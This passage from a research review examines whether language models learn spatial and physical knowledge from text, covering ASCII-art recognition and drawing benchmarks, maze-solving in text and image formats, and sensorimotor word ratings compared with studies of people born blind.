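Models can learn this skill without images. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that found it in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The result shows that learning to predict text can teach a model to measure something that isn't explicit in its tokens. But because line breaks are common in training data, it doesn't show that the skill extends to unfamiliar layouts. The skill also involves only one dimension, whereas recognizing an ASCII face requires relating characters on different lines.

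The study is also relevant to the earlier probe that failed to find a detailed plan in a model before it started drawing. Gurnee and colleagues also began with probes, but made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model did not represent separately. They then used sparse features to identify what to look for.

### Tests of how text looks

In a 2024 paper first titled *Tasks That Language Models Don't Learn*, Lee and Lim argued that models trained only on language miss its physical side, such as the shapes of letters and the sounds of words. They devised ten tasks in which a model sorts new items into two groups after seeing 50 labelled examples, without being told the rule. In one task, the items in the first group each contain one random capital letter. In others, they rhyme, end with punctuation or repeat a word. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Six leading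 models averaged between 45 and 60 per cent, while people scored 100.

The usual ways of improving performance did not help. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did no better than the 13-billion-parameter version, and asking models to reason step by step generally lowered their scores. Training GPT-3.5 on 1,000 further examples of each task made no significant difference.

But these results are weak evidence about how well the models recognize the appearance of text. The models had to discover each rule as well as apply it, and some of the rules barely depend on how text looks. A model can detect "fast fast" just by checking whether a token occurs twice, yet none of the six scored above 54 per cent on repeated words. They probably had trouble finding that rule.

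Later models did much better, with GPT-4o averaging 75.0 per cent and Claude 3 Opus 76.2. Both accept images, but so does LLaVA 34B, which averaged only 54.9. Lee and Lim could not explain the improvement. The higher scores rule out the strong reading of their original title, because they show that language models can learn these tasks, though not necessarily from text alone.

*Testing the Depth of ChatGPT's Comprehension via Cross-Modal Tasks Based on ASCII-Art* (Bayani, 2024) gave a more directly visual test to GPT-3.5, a model nominally trained only on text. Bayani generated random arrangements of boxes, so the drawings could not be in the training data, and asked which of three options matched a reference picture after a change. The model was right 90.5 per cent of the time when the picture had shifted position, but only 34 to 35 per cent when it had rotated by 90 degrees. Guessing would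 score 33.3 per cent. Bayani suggests that indentation explains the difference. Writers often indent a block of text, which shifts every line without altering it, but they almost never turn the lines into columns. GPT-3.5 also had to redraw rotated pictures, and none of the 30 attempts that Bayani inspected was largely correct.

### Recognizing ASCII art

Larger collections of ASCII art test whether models recognize what a picture shows. *ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,526 pictures by human artists, and models choose the subject of each from four options. People averaged 98.3 per cent. In the study's current version, GPT-5 scored highest of the models given text input, but well below people. It was 20 points ahead of the best open model, DeepSeek-V3. Across models, scores correlated strongly (0.85) with scores on a separate test of understanding pictures written as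 code. This suggests the two abilities have something in common, though more capable models may just do better on both.

*ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave models the same art as text and as an image, again with four options. GPT-5-mini scored 61.4 per cent on text and 77.3 on images, and GPT-4o scored 75.6 and 77.5. Among models that received only text, GPT-3.5 scored 40.0 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 34.5. Both collections came largely from public galleries, so some models had probably been trained on the pictures together with their titles.

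Scores were far lower when models had no easy set of options to choose from. In *Unlocking the Latent Canvas*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the subject freely. Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 30.5 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 15.0, GPT-5.2 14.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 8.0. Chong's test used random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits drawn in more than 50 ASCII typefaces, and no model read any string correctly. One wrong character makes a whole answer wrong, but even Gemini 3 Flash, whose answers to the text version were closest, averaged only 39 per cent similarity to the correct strings. It averaged 55 per cent on images of the same strings but still solved none, so the tokenizer cannot be the only obstacle. The newest models in these tests date from late 2025, and later ones may do better.

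Jia and colleagues suspect that tokenization is nevertheless the main bottleneck for text input, because it obscures which characters line up vertically. Training the text-only model Qwen3-8B on pictures and correct answers did not help (its score fell from 28.3 to 26.2 per cent). Training it on GPT-5's explanations of the parts of each picture raised the score to 35.7 per cent. Jia and colleagues doubt this improved the model's perception. They think the model learned to identify and combine memorized fragments.

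### Training models to draw layouts

Drawing practice may help more than recognition practice. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to draw and recognize ASCII art, using about 7,000 pieces. On new requests, an automated judge's rating of its drawings rose from 0.34 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to Sonnet 4.5's 0.72. Its recognition improved mostly on familiar subjects, rising from 3 to 29 per cent for new pictures of kinds of things in the training set but only from 4 to 11 per cent for other kinds. The model trained on both tasks recognized only about 12 more pictures out of 200 than one trained on recognition alone.

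*Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on grids of labelled objects, with descriptions such as "A is above B", so the models did not need to know what anything looks like. All six models were better at describing a grid than at drawing one from a description. GPT-4.1 scored 72.5 per cent on describing and 53.6 per cent on drawing, and the text-only gpt-oss-20b scored 58.1 and 44.0.

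Sharma and colleagues found the opposite pattern with drawings of objects, and the difference in content helps explain why. A model can read a grid one relation between two labels at a time, but to draw the grid it has to satisfy every relation at once. A cat is easier to draw than to recognize because the model can draw it from a standard template, while recognizing its outline requires combining many marks that are meaningless on their own. Huang and colleagues' scoring also somewhat favoured reading. They scored reading by the share of a model's own statements that were true, so the model could keep to easy ones, but scored drawing by the share of all the given relations that the grid showed correctly.

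Poor sketches also harmed reasoning. Qwen3-30B answered 75.0 per cent of spatial questions correctly from the description alone, 66.6 per cent when it drew a grid first, and 83.7 per cent when given a correct grid. The researchers then trained this model on 4,000 examples of drawing grids, reading them, or both. The table gives the results as percentages. In the last four columns, the model answered from text without drawing. The last three columns are benchmarks made by other researchers.

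| Training | Drawing | Reading | Spatial questions | StepGame | bAbI task 19 | SpartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 55.8 | 75.0 | 54.9 | 17.8 | 26.5 |
| Drawing | 67.9 | 53.5 | 82.2 | 64.8 | 34.8 | 69.8 |
| Reading | 24.1 | 66.5 | 73.7 | 48.8 | 28.5 | 70.7 |
| Both | 64.6 | 68.4 | 82.7 | 63.3 | 38.4 | 75.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that learning to draw layouts gives a model spatial understanding that carries over to ordinary text. The clearest support is that drawing practice raised scores on their own spatial questions and on StepGame, which tests chains of directions, while reading practice lowered both. The largest gain, on SpartQA, is weaker evidence because reading practice raised that score just as much. The cause may be something both kinds of training taught, such as how to format an answer. The experiment also used only one model.

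### From a shared feature to a usable concept

The eye feature shows that a model can represent very different strings in a partly common way. Any later part of the network that responds to this feature can generalize across formats, treating an eye typed in characters, an eye drawn in code and the word "eye" alike without learning about each separately. In the smile experiment, changing a direction found in prose even changed what the model drew.

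The model may recognize a face without relying on the eye feature. Tarng and colleagues found that features tied to upcoming words, such as the one for "smile", steered drawings better than features that respond to what is already in the input, so the model may use partly separate features for recognizing and drawing. Researchers could test whether recognition depends on the eye feature by suppressing it while the model processes an unlabelled face and checking whether the model can still identify the picture. The line-breaking study included a test of this kind, so it has stronger evidence that the model uses what it represents.

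Even a feature the model does use may cover only easy cases. Sonnet 4.5 has shared features for eyes and mouths, at least in its base version, but the finished model could name only 15 per cent of Zheng and colleagues' ASCII pictures. Smiley faces are among the most common pictures made of characters, and a feature that responds to them might not respond to an unusual drawing of an owl.

It is also unknown whether the feature responds to anything other than text, because Tarng and colleagues tested only pictures written as characters or code. According to *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026), the same concept may lie along one direction for images and another for text, even in a system designed to represent both together. An eye feature that responds to SVG, ASCII art and prose might therefore stay inactive when the model receives a photograph of an eye.

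## Solving mazes described in text

A model can recognize a typed smiley face from a few nearby marks, but a route through a maze depends on many cells, and one wrong step invalidates it. Mazes therefore test whether a model can use a layout as well as represent parts of it. Experimenters can also generate new mazes without limit, which reduces the chance that the model saw the test mazes in training. The cheese experiment used mazes to find out which goal a network had learned, whereas the following studies give the model a destination and measure whether it gets there.

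### One maze in two forms

Take a maze with three rows and three columns, whose cells have coordinates (row, column) counted from zero at the top left. The start is (0,0) and the goal is (2,1), in the middle of the bottom row. One way to describe the maze is to list every pair of connected cells:

```
(1,0)-(2,0)   (0,1)-(0,2)   (0,0)-(0,1)   (1,2)-(2,2)
(2,0)-(2,1)   (0,1)-(1,1)   (0,2)-(1,2)   (1,0)-(1,1)
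```

The start appears in only one pair, with (0,1). From (0,1), one branch goes through (0,2) and (1,2) to a dead end at (2,2). The solver then goes back to (0,1) and takes the other branch through (1,1), (1,0) and (2,0) to the goal, which is five moves from the start. The solver never has to work out where any cell is. The list describes a graph, a set of points and the connections between them, so the same procedure would work if people's names replaced the coordinates.

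The same maze as a grid of characters, with # for walls, S for the start and E for the goal, looks like this:

```
#######
#S....#
###.#.#
#...#.#
#.###.#
#..E#.#
#######
```

In the grid, the solver has to work out the connections itself. To find out whether (0,1) connects to the cell below it, a model must locate the character directly underneath, which comes eight characters later in the string. That character is a dot, so the two cells are connected, and the lower cell is another eight characters on. However, the grid shows how the cells are arranged. A person can see that (1,1) is directly above the goal with a wall in between, which the list conveys only by leaving that pair out. A solver that headed straight for the goal would go right, then down, and then run into this wall.

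### How the written form changes the score

A solver with a general grasp of the maze should do about equally well whether it reads the maze as a list or a grid. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, tested this with 50 mazes of each size from 5×5 to 9×9. Asked to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 80 per cent of the 7×7 mazes from lists but only 16 per cent from grids. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 60 and 8 per cent, and DeepSeek-Chat 40 and 14. GPT-5-mini had a much smaller gap, with 24 and 16 per cent, and did slightly better with grids on 5×5 mazes.

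Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on methods tied to one format and have no abstract understanding of space. But the grid scores are suspiciously similar for such different models, and the cause may be something in the test, such as confusion over how the grid's characters correspond to coordinates. Without worked examples in the prompt, the four models' best scores on 5×5 grids all fell between 30 and 38 per cent. Asking Gemini to reason step by step raised its score on 5×5 lists from 8 to 86 per cent but left its score on 5×5 grids at exactly 34. The scoring rule may also have lowered all the scores, because an answer counted only if it exactly matched one stored route, although the mazes contained loops and could have more than one good route. This rule applied to lists too, so it cannot explain the gap between list and grid scores.

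Using only lists, the researchers also asked follow-up questions about whether one cell in the same maze was closer to a second cell than to a third, measured along the paths. The fourth question repeated the first. GPT-5-mini answered all of these correctly on 5×5 mazes, which is hard to reconcile with its score of about 30 per cent for finding routes through mazes of that size. Gemini did a full search both times it answered the repeated question. Claude often referred back to its earlier analysis, but its answers were about as accurate as guessing.

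In another set, the third question was meant to be easier for a model that remembered its first two answers. Gemini did 2.6 percentage points better on it than on the first two, and GPT-5-mini did 2.2 points worse. Li and colleagues take the lack of reuse of earlier work as evidence that models don't build up knowledge of a maze. The scores are weak evidence for this, because the third question compares two distances that neither earlier question covers. Gemini's repeated search is not much stronger evidence, because a solver with a good map of the maze might still write out the same search twice.

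A later study, *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why grids are hard. It gave models a text grid from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, and asked what a single move would do. The text-only model Qwen3-8B was right 85.7 per cent of the time when it could reason in writing first and 22.3 per cent when it could not; guessing would score 20 per cent. Three vision-language models that mostly answered without reasoning first also did little better than guessing. When the study replaced the grid with a statement of what was in the two cells ahead of the player, the same three models scored between 89 and 98 per cent, so they knew the rules but could not find the right cells in the grid.

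### Finding the way without a map

In those tests the model received the whole maze at once. *MazeEval* (Einarsson, 2025) gave models much less: their own coordinates, the goal's coordinates, and the number of cells they could move in each direction before hitting a wall. The model chose one move at a time and also received a record of every position it had visited and the distances reported there, so it could in principle assemble a map.

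Eight models each attempted five mazes of every size from 5×5 to 15×15, stopping if they failed all five at one size. OpenAI's o3 solved every maze. In further trials, it solved a 30×30 maze but failed a 40×40 one. The other models' success rates fell steeply from about 9×9. The largest maze that Claude Sonnet 4 solved in English was 12×12, and Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 11×11. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none larger than 8×8, and GPT-4o-mini solved none of any size.

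Every failed run ended because the model had entered the same cell ten times. The models seldom walked into walls, so they could interpret the distances in front of them, but they evidently failed to use the record of their moves in the prompt. Einarsson concludes that they cannot integrate information into a spatial memory. However, the test's limits made this kind of failure likely, because a model wandering in one corner of a 9×9 maze would usually enter some cell ten times long before it reached the limit of 243 moves.

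Small models were still bad at this kind of play a year later. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did no better than random moves in mazes of 5×4 cells or larger, some of which contained pits and rivers.

Einarsson ran the same mazes with the instructions and the names of the directions in Icelandic. The coordinates and distances didn't change, so a skill that doesn't depend on language should have produced the same results. The table gives the largest maze that each model solved at least once in July 2025.

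| Model | English | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15×15 or more | 15×15 or more |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12×12 | 8×8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11×11 | 8×8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11×11 | 8×8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8×8 | 7×7 |
| GPT-4o | 8×8 | 8×8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8×8 | 8×8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | none | none |

With all the models pooled, the advantage of English was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). No single model's difference remained significant after correction for eight comparisons, which is unsurprising with five mazes per size. Einarsson infers that spatial reasoning in language models comes from linguistic patterns and depends on how much text they have in a language. The results also fit a more modest reading, that a model may have one navigation skill for all languages but follow instructions less reliably in Icelandic, with small lapses adding up over dozens of moves. The results for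 o3 slightly favour this reading, since it had more than enough skill for the mazes and did no worse in Icelandic.

### Where a route goes wrong

A failed route doesn't show which part of the task the model could not do. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026) separated three parts: judging which neighbouring cells are open, choosing a branch at a junction, and keeping track of the goal's overall direction. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on mazes from 3×3 to 30×30, each with exactly one route.

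The first experiment compared formats on mazes up to 7×7. On average, the models solved 34 per cent from a list of open cells, 27 per cent from a description in words and 15 per cent from a character grid. DeepSeek-V3, which accepts only text, did best, with 70 per cent from lists and 30 per cent from grids. GPT-4o, which accepts images, solved 15 per cent from lists and 14 per cent from grids. A model can therefore solve small mazes without training on images, and such training gave no obvious advantage here.

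The researchers used lists from then on, and found that the models almost never gave a whole route correctly once mazes reached 10×10. At that size, DeepSeek-V3 solved 6 per cent and the other two models solved none. The models could still answer some single questions about these mazes. GPT-4o gave the right heading in 76 per cent of cases and chose the right branch at a junction in 62 per cent, where guessing would score 25. The models could also read the text, since they listed the open cells of a given row almost perfectly even at 30×30.

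Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models have the separate abilities but cannot combine them over a long route, which overstates what these three models could do. They correctly identified the open directions from a cell in a 10×10 maze only 34 to 38 per cent of the time, and on average they recognized dead ends not much better than guessing. A small supplementary test of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini supports the conclusion better. In 20×20 mazes, it named the open directions almost perfectly and the heading in about 88 per cent of cases, but it solved no whole maze of 15×15 or larger.

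Much of the collapse follows from simple arithmetic. If a model chooses correctly at each junction with probability *p*, independently of its other choices, it gets through *k* junctions with probability *pᵏ*. At 10×10 the three models averaged 48 per cent on single junction questions, and a route had about 5.5 junctions:

0.48^5.5 ≈ 0.02

This matches the 2 per cent of mazes that the models solved. Jiang and colleagues argue that another factor contributes, because the models chose correctly less often at junctions during a route than when asked about a junction separately (30 against 48 per cent at 10×10, and 12 against 40 per cent at 30×30). But a model that has already taken a wrong branch can be right at the next junction only by turning back, and these models escaped from dead ends at most 2 per cent of the time. Earlier mistakes may therefore explain some of the drop in accuracy.

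The researchers also classified the first error in 1,484 failed attempts. About 59 per cent were wrong choices at junctions, 39 per cent were local errors and 1 per cent were errors in overall direction. The most common local error was a jump to a non-adjacent cell, so the models lost track of their position more often than they moved through walls. Direction errors build up slowly, as Jiang and colleagues note, so a count of first errors will tend to miss them.

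In the last experiment, an ordinary program walked along the corridors and backed out of dead ends, while the model only chose branches at junctions. This raised GPT-4o's success from 2 to 94 per cent at 7×7 and from 0 to 80 per cent at 10×10. When the program neither told the model that it was at a junction nor backed out of dead ends, GPT-4o solved only 8 per cent at 7×7. The improvement is weaker evidence of the model's judgment than it seems, because a program that never gets stuck will eventually reach the goal even with random choices. At 10×10, GPT-4o made 49 junction decisions on average for a route with five or six junctions, so much of its success depended on the program backing out of dead ends. A fair comparison would give random choices the same limit.

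### What training on mazes adds

General models learn about mazes incidentally, if at all. In *AlphaMaze*, Dao and Vu (2025) trained a language model specifically to solve them. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason by training on outputs from DeepSeek's R1. The text gave each cell's coordinates, which of its sides had walls, and whether it was the start or the target. All the mazes were 5×5, and half of the 100 test mazes needed four moves or fewer.

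In Dao and Vu's study, the original model solved none of the test mazes, either before or after supervised fine-tuning (further training to imitate example answers) on complete routes. Fine-tuning on 500,000 examples that worked through the maze one step at a time raised the score to 86 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 93. Li and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an older language model, on 8,000 mazes written as lists of connections, and it found the route in 80.6 per cent of new 5×5 mazes. Their result casts doubt on Dao and Vu's conclusion that step-by-step reasoning is necessary.

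Dao and Vu also report that after reinforcement learning the model sometimes changed course halfway through, which they compare to moments of insight. This behaviour may be largely imitation, because the model was first fine-tuned on a quarter of a million examples of self-correction. These made up half of the fine-tuning data, and each contained a wrong path, a message to start again and then the correct solution.

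It is hard to tell how much of AlphaMaze's skill came from its earlier training on text, because a network can learn to solve mazes without any. In *Loopholing All the Way* (2026), an eight-layer network trained only on 1,000 mazes solved about 91 per cent of new 20×20 ones. The clearest sign of transfer is in Menlo's *AlphaMaze* (2025), which reports that the model learned well when the maze was in ordinary text and poorly when the developers added new tokens to the vocabulary for walls and moves. The model already had representations of digits and of words such as "up" and "wall", but the new tokens had no learned meaning. Menlo also found that reinforcement learning was difficult without fine-tuning first, so what the model had learned from text was not enough for it to discover a method by trial and error. Training an identical network from random starting values on the same mazes would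 directly measure how much the text training contributed.

The trained skill also seems narrow. The test mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes, so they were new but from the same distribution. According to *AlphaSpace* (2025), a follow-up project, the approach has trouble with larger and more complex environments. Li and colleagues measured this with T5. After training on 5×5 mazes, its score fell from 80.6 per cent at that size to 40.7 at 6×6 and 9.3 at 9×9. The skill carried over better to smaller mazes. After training on 9×9 mazes, T5 still solved 77.8 per cent of the 5×5 ones.

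### Text compared with images

If language models reason best over text, they should solve a maze made of characters more easily than the same maze shown as an image. Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues tested this in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), using a benchmark based on studies of human and animal cognition. Models moved through each maze one step at a time, with the full layout in view. GPT-4o reached the goal in 21.5 per cent of the character mazes and 10.4 per cent of the image mazes. Mistral 123B, tested only on text, scored 14.8 per cent, below GPT-4o and above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

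People, by contrast, did better with images than with text on a related task, in which they followed a walk through an environment and then picked the correct map of it from four. They were right every time when they saw the walk as a series of map images, but only 66.7 per cent of the time when they saw it as arrays of characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 30.0 per cent of the time with images and 51.7 per cent with characters.

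*From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) found a much larger gap in Claude models from spring 2026. When Zhang and colleagues tested mazes as well as Sokoban in November 2026, the gap had closed for the strongest models. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved in each study, including the 2024 figures from Ramakrishnan and colleagues. The mazes and rules differed between studies, so only the two scores within each row are directly comparable.

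| Date | Model | From text | From images |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GPT-4o | 21.5 | 10.4 |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 2 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90 | 31 |
| November 2026 | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 48.9 | 13.8 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.1 | 82.2 | 89.3 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.7 | 97.8 |

In the weaker models, the gap between mazes given as text and mazes shown as images comes mostly from misreading the picture. Zhang and colleagues trained only the part of the Qwen model that processes images, using questions about what each cell of a Sokoban board contained. The model's score on mazes shown as images rose from 13.8 to 67.1 per cent, although the training included no mazes and left the language part unchanged. The language part could already plan a route when given an accurate layout.

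High scores on plain mazes do not extend to every kind of maze. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), three reasoning models from the Claude, Kimi and Qwen families succeeded in 6 of 150 attempts at mazes that could include switches, gates and distracting objects. They solved none of the 14×14 mazes and none with a gate.

### A map, a search or a mixture

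A model could solve these mazes by using an internal layout that preserves directions and distances (a spatial model) or by searching a graph, as with the list of connections above. The written reasoning looks like search. Rodríguez Salgado found that Claude models, when given an image of a maze, first wrote out the grid row by row, then tried a path, backed up when they hit a wall, and tried another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this even when told not to.

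Models also solve more mazes when they can reason for longer. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 was given 100 mazes as images. It solved 12 with reasoning turned off, 85 with a little reasoning and 91 with more. With reasoning off, it still solved all eight mazes that had few or no walls, so it could read the images. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 100 but only four of ten 20×20 mazes, and three of those four had no route. Two of its failures came from running out of tokens. Rodríguez Salgado concludes that the models search by brute force in words. This fits the evidence, but a solver with an internal map would also need more steps for a longer route, and OpenAI does not show its models' full reasoning.

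Models have generally done better with lists of connections, which are nearly ready to search, than with grids. This also suggests that they search through connections, but they use the coordinates too. Li and colleagues found that models without instructions to reason most often failed by heading straight for the goal and ignoring the walls, which a pure graph search would not do. Jiang and colleagues' models were also better at giving the goal's direction than at most other questions, although a model can work that out by subtracting one pair of coordinates from another. The evidence best fits a search through connections that is written out step by step and guided by arithmetic on coordinates. The strongest models of late 2026 may do more than this internally, but we can't tell from their scores alone.

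A better test would replace the small maze's coordinates with arbitrary words and state only the direction of each connection, such as "the lamp is right of the cup". Suppose (1,1) is the lamp and the goal is the spoon. They are not directly connected, but the route from the lamp to the spoon goes left, down and right, so the spoon must be directly below the lamp. The experimenter then asks how long the route from the start would be if there were a door in the lamp's lower wall. A solver that had built a layout would answer three moves instead of five, while one that had stored only which cells connect could not tell where the door leads.

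A model that can write as much as it likes could work out coordinates in writing, so the experimenter should also ask for an immediate answer. The most direct evidence would come from the internal activity of a text-only model such as gpt-oss. Researchers could look for activity that represents the model's current position in the maze and replace it with the activity for another cell, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the character count. If the model then continued from the new cell, whether the maze was described as a list, a grid or a set of named objects, it would have a map that it uses in all three formats.

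## Knowing and controlling physical things from text alone

A maze typed out as text contains everything needed to solve it, but text often leaves out everyday physical knowledge because people seldom write down what everyone already knows. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave an example on the Lex Fridman Podcast of an object on a table, which moves when someone pushes the table. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," LeCun said, and he predicted that a machine trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", would never learn it.

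The prediction failed within about a year. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained on text, could answer that the object would move with the table, and current models find such questions easy. But a correct answer from a recent model is weak evidence of physical knowledge, because the example became well known and transcripts of the interview are online. A better test would vary the situation. An object keeps its place on a moving table only if friction can accelerate it as fast as the table accelerates, which requires

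*a* ≤ *μg*

Here *a* is the table's acceleration, *μ* measures the grip between the two surfaces, and *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. If *μ* is 0.3 for a phone, the phone slides when the table accelerates faster than about 2.9 metres per second squared. It moves with the table under a gentle push and slides under a hard jerk, while a marble rolls in both cases. An experimenter could ask about many combinations of objects, surfaces and pushes that nobody has described.

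LeCun's argument also has a gap, because even if no text explains the fact, plenty of text depends on it. In stories, people bump into tables and spill coffee, and waiters cross rooms with glasses on a tray. Representing how supported objects move makes such passages easier to predict, so a model could learn the fact without ever reading it stated.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun makes a later version of the argument, based on quantity. He estimates that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so a four-year-old has received around 10¹⁵ bytes through it, about 50 times as much as a body of text that would take 170,000 years to read. Raw bytes exaggerate the difference, since most of what reaches the eye in one second is nearly the same as in the second before. People born blind also learn a good deal about how things look without this input.

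### Rating words by sense and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests how much physical knowledge text leaves out by comparing models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from thousands of people. Seven of the rated qualities, such as how pleasant or concrete a thing is, did not refer to a particular sense or movement. Six concerned the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five concerned actions with a part of the body, such as the hand and arm. A typical question was how much people experience a flower by smelling it. The models at first replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

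Xu and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if a model and people put the words in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. GPT-3.5 reached 0.90 for pleasantness and 0.71 for concreteness. GPT-4, which they describe as trained on text and images, reached 0.93 for both. GPT-4's correlations were lower for touch (0.76) and for hand and arm actions (0.66), although these were among its better results for senses and movements.

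People also disagree with each other, so the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed among themselves. The table shows the number of qualities for which they found no evidence that the model agreed less closely.

| Kind of quality | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
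| Senses (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Movements (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The two text-only models fell short on every sense and every movement. Xu and colleagues also compared how words relate to each other in the models' and people's ratings. Pasta, for example, should be closer to noodles than to roses. They used each model's and each person's ratings to calculate the distance between every two words, then correlated the model's distances with the person's. For the two OpenAI models, the correlations averaged about 0.41 for the general qualities, 0.39 for the senses and 0.19 for movements. For the two Google models, they averaged about 0.31, 0.08 and 0.09. Movements were clearly the weakest area only for OpenAI's models.

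Xu and colleagues suggest that training on images explains much of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. GPT-4 improved most on qualities that people associate with sight, and the strength of this association accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement, compared with 26 per cent for Gemini's improvement over PaLM. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and it also improved on qualities that pictures barely show, such as taste, which has almost no correlation with sight in people's ratings (0.01). GPT-3.5 agreed with individual people about taste less than people agreed with each other, by 2.79 standard deviations. For GPT-4, the gap was 0.05.

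Two other results count against images as the main explanation. Gemini did not match people on any of the senses, although it had trained on images. DeepSeek-V3, which accepts only text, did about as well as GPT-4 in a supplementary test. Xu and colleagues cite DeepSeek's result to support their view that language models still have trouble with senses and movements.

The wording of the question also matters. GPT-4's correlation with people was 0.88 when the researchers used a related set of human ratings, on how easily a person can grasp a thing. The correlation was 0.66 on the vaguer question of how much people experience a thing through the hand and arm, which GPT-4 seems to have had more trouble judging.

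Low agreement may therefore arise partly because a model has not learned how people use a rating scale. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images. Its ratings of how much people experience things by sight correlated at −0.08 with people's ratings, another sign that training on images does not guarantee good ratings. The researchers fine-tuned it on people's ratings of English words, and its agreement with people about how the words relate rose from 0.19 to 0.72 on a separate test set.

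Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings also helped with English words, raising the score to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet agreement about movements rose from 0.105 to 0.345. A couple of thousand ratings contain no direct information about how things named by words outside the set feel or sound, so the model must already have had much of that information, and the training taught it to express it as numbers.

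However, the improvement depended on the fine-tuning task. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about the senses, its ratings of individual words were on average no closer to people's than before. Wu, Conde and colleagues describe the successful fine-tuning as a reorganization of the model's representations. But they measured only the model's ratings, which could also have improved because the model learned the rating task better, with little change in how it represents a flower.

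### What people born blind learn from language

People who have never seen can learn about colour only indirectly, mostly through language. They might remember what sighted people tell them or work out how things look from other knowledge. LeCun assumes something like the first in his argument about the table, where he treats unstated facts as impossible to learn from text.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, ran a test that separates the two. They gave 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people the names of 30 animals on cards, in Braille or print, and asked them to sort the cards by shape, by skin texture and by colour. If blind people mainly remember descriptions, they should agree with sighted people most about whatever is easiest to put into words. That was colour, which scored 0.47 on an index of how consistently sighted people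 labelled their groups, compared with 0.17 for texture and 0.11 for shape.

Agreement between blind and sighted people showed the opposite pattern. Their sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Blind participants seem to have inferred an animal's appearance from its kind and habitat. For example, they treated bats as textured like mammals and shaped like birds. This inference works well for shape but less well for colour, which varies too much between related animals. It also misses exceptions. Only the sighted participants grouped the hippo, rhino, elephant and pig because of their skin.

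*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), a follow-up by Kim and other colleagues, examined colour in more detail. Barratt, a writer for the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, reports that blind people's inferences about the colours of new objects closely resembled those of sighted people. They needed to know only an object's category. For familiar objects, both groups judged that two stop signs are more likely to be the same colour than two cars. A stop sign's colour is part of how it works, so a person can infer that all stop signs match without ever having seen one.

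In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours would serve the purpose of one object, such as a book of fairy tales, but not the other, such as an instruction manual.

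Sighted people, blind people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects for which colours are useful. An individual sighted person's answers correlated at 0.72 on average with those of a separate sighted group. For blind people the figure was 0.59, and GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. GPT-4 may have been trained on images, so the result is only suggestive evidence of what models can learn from text alone.

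The researchers then looked at the difference in colours within each pair. On this measure, GPT-4 agreed with blind people (0.60) but not reliably with sighted people (0.23), while blind and sighted people agreed with each other (0.51). Hauptman and colleagues infer that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colour from language in partly different ways. The evidence for this is weak, because with only 30 pairs the gap between 0.51 and 0.23 could be due to chance. GPT-4 did differ greatly from people on one item, giving tape for scrapbooking far more colours than they did.

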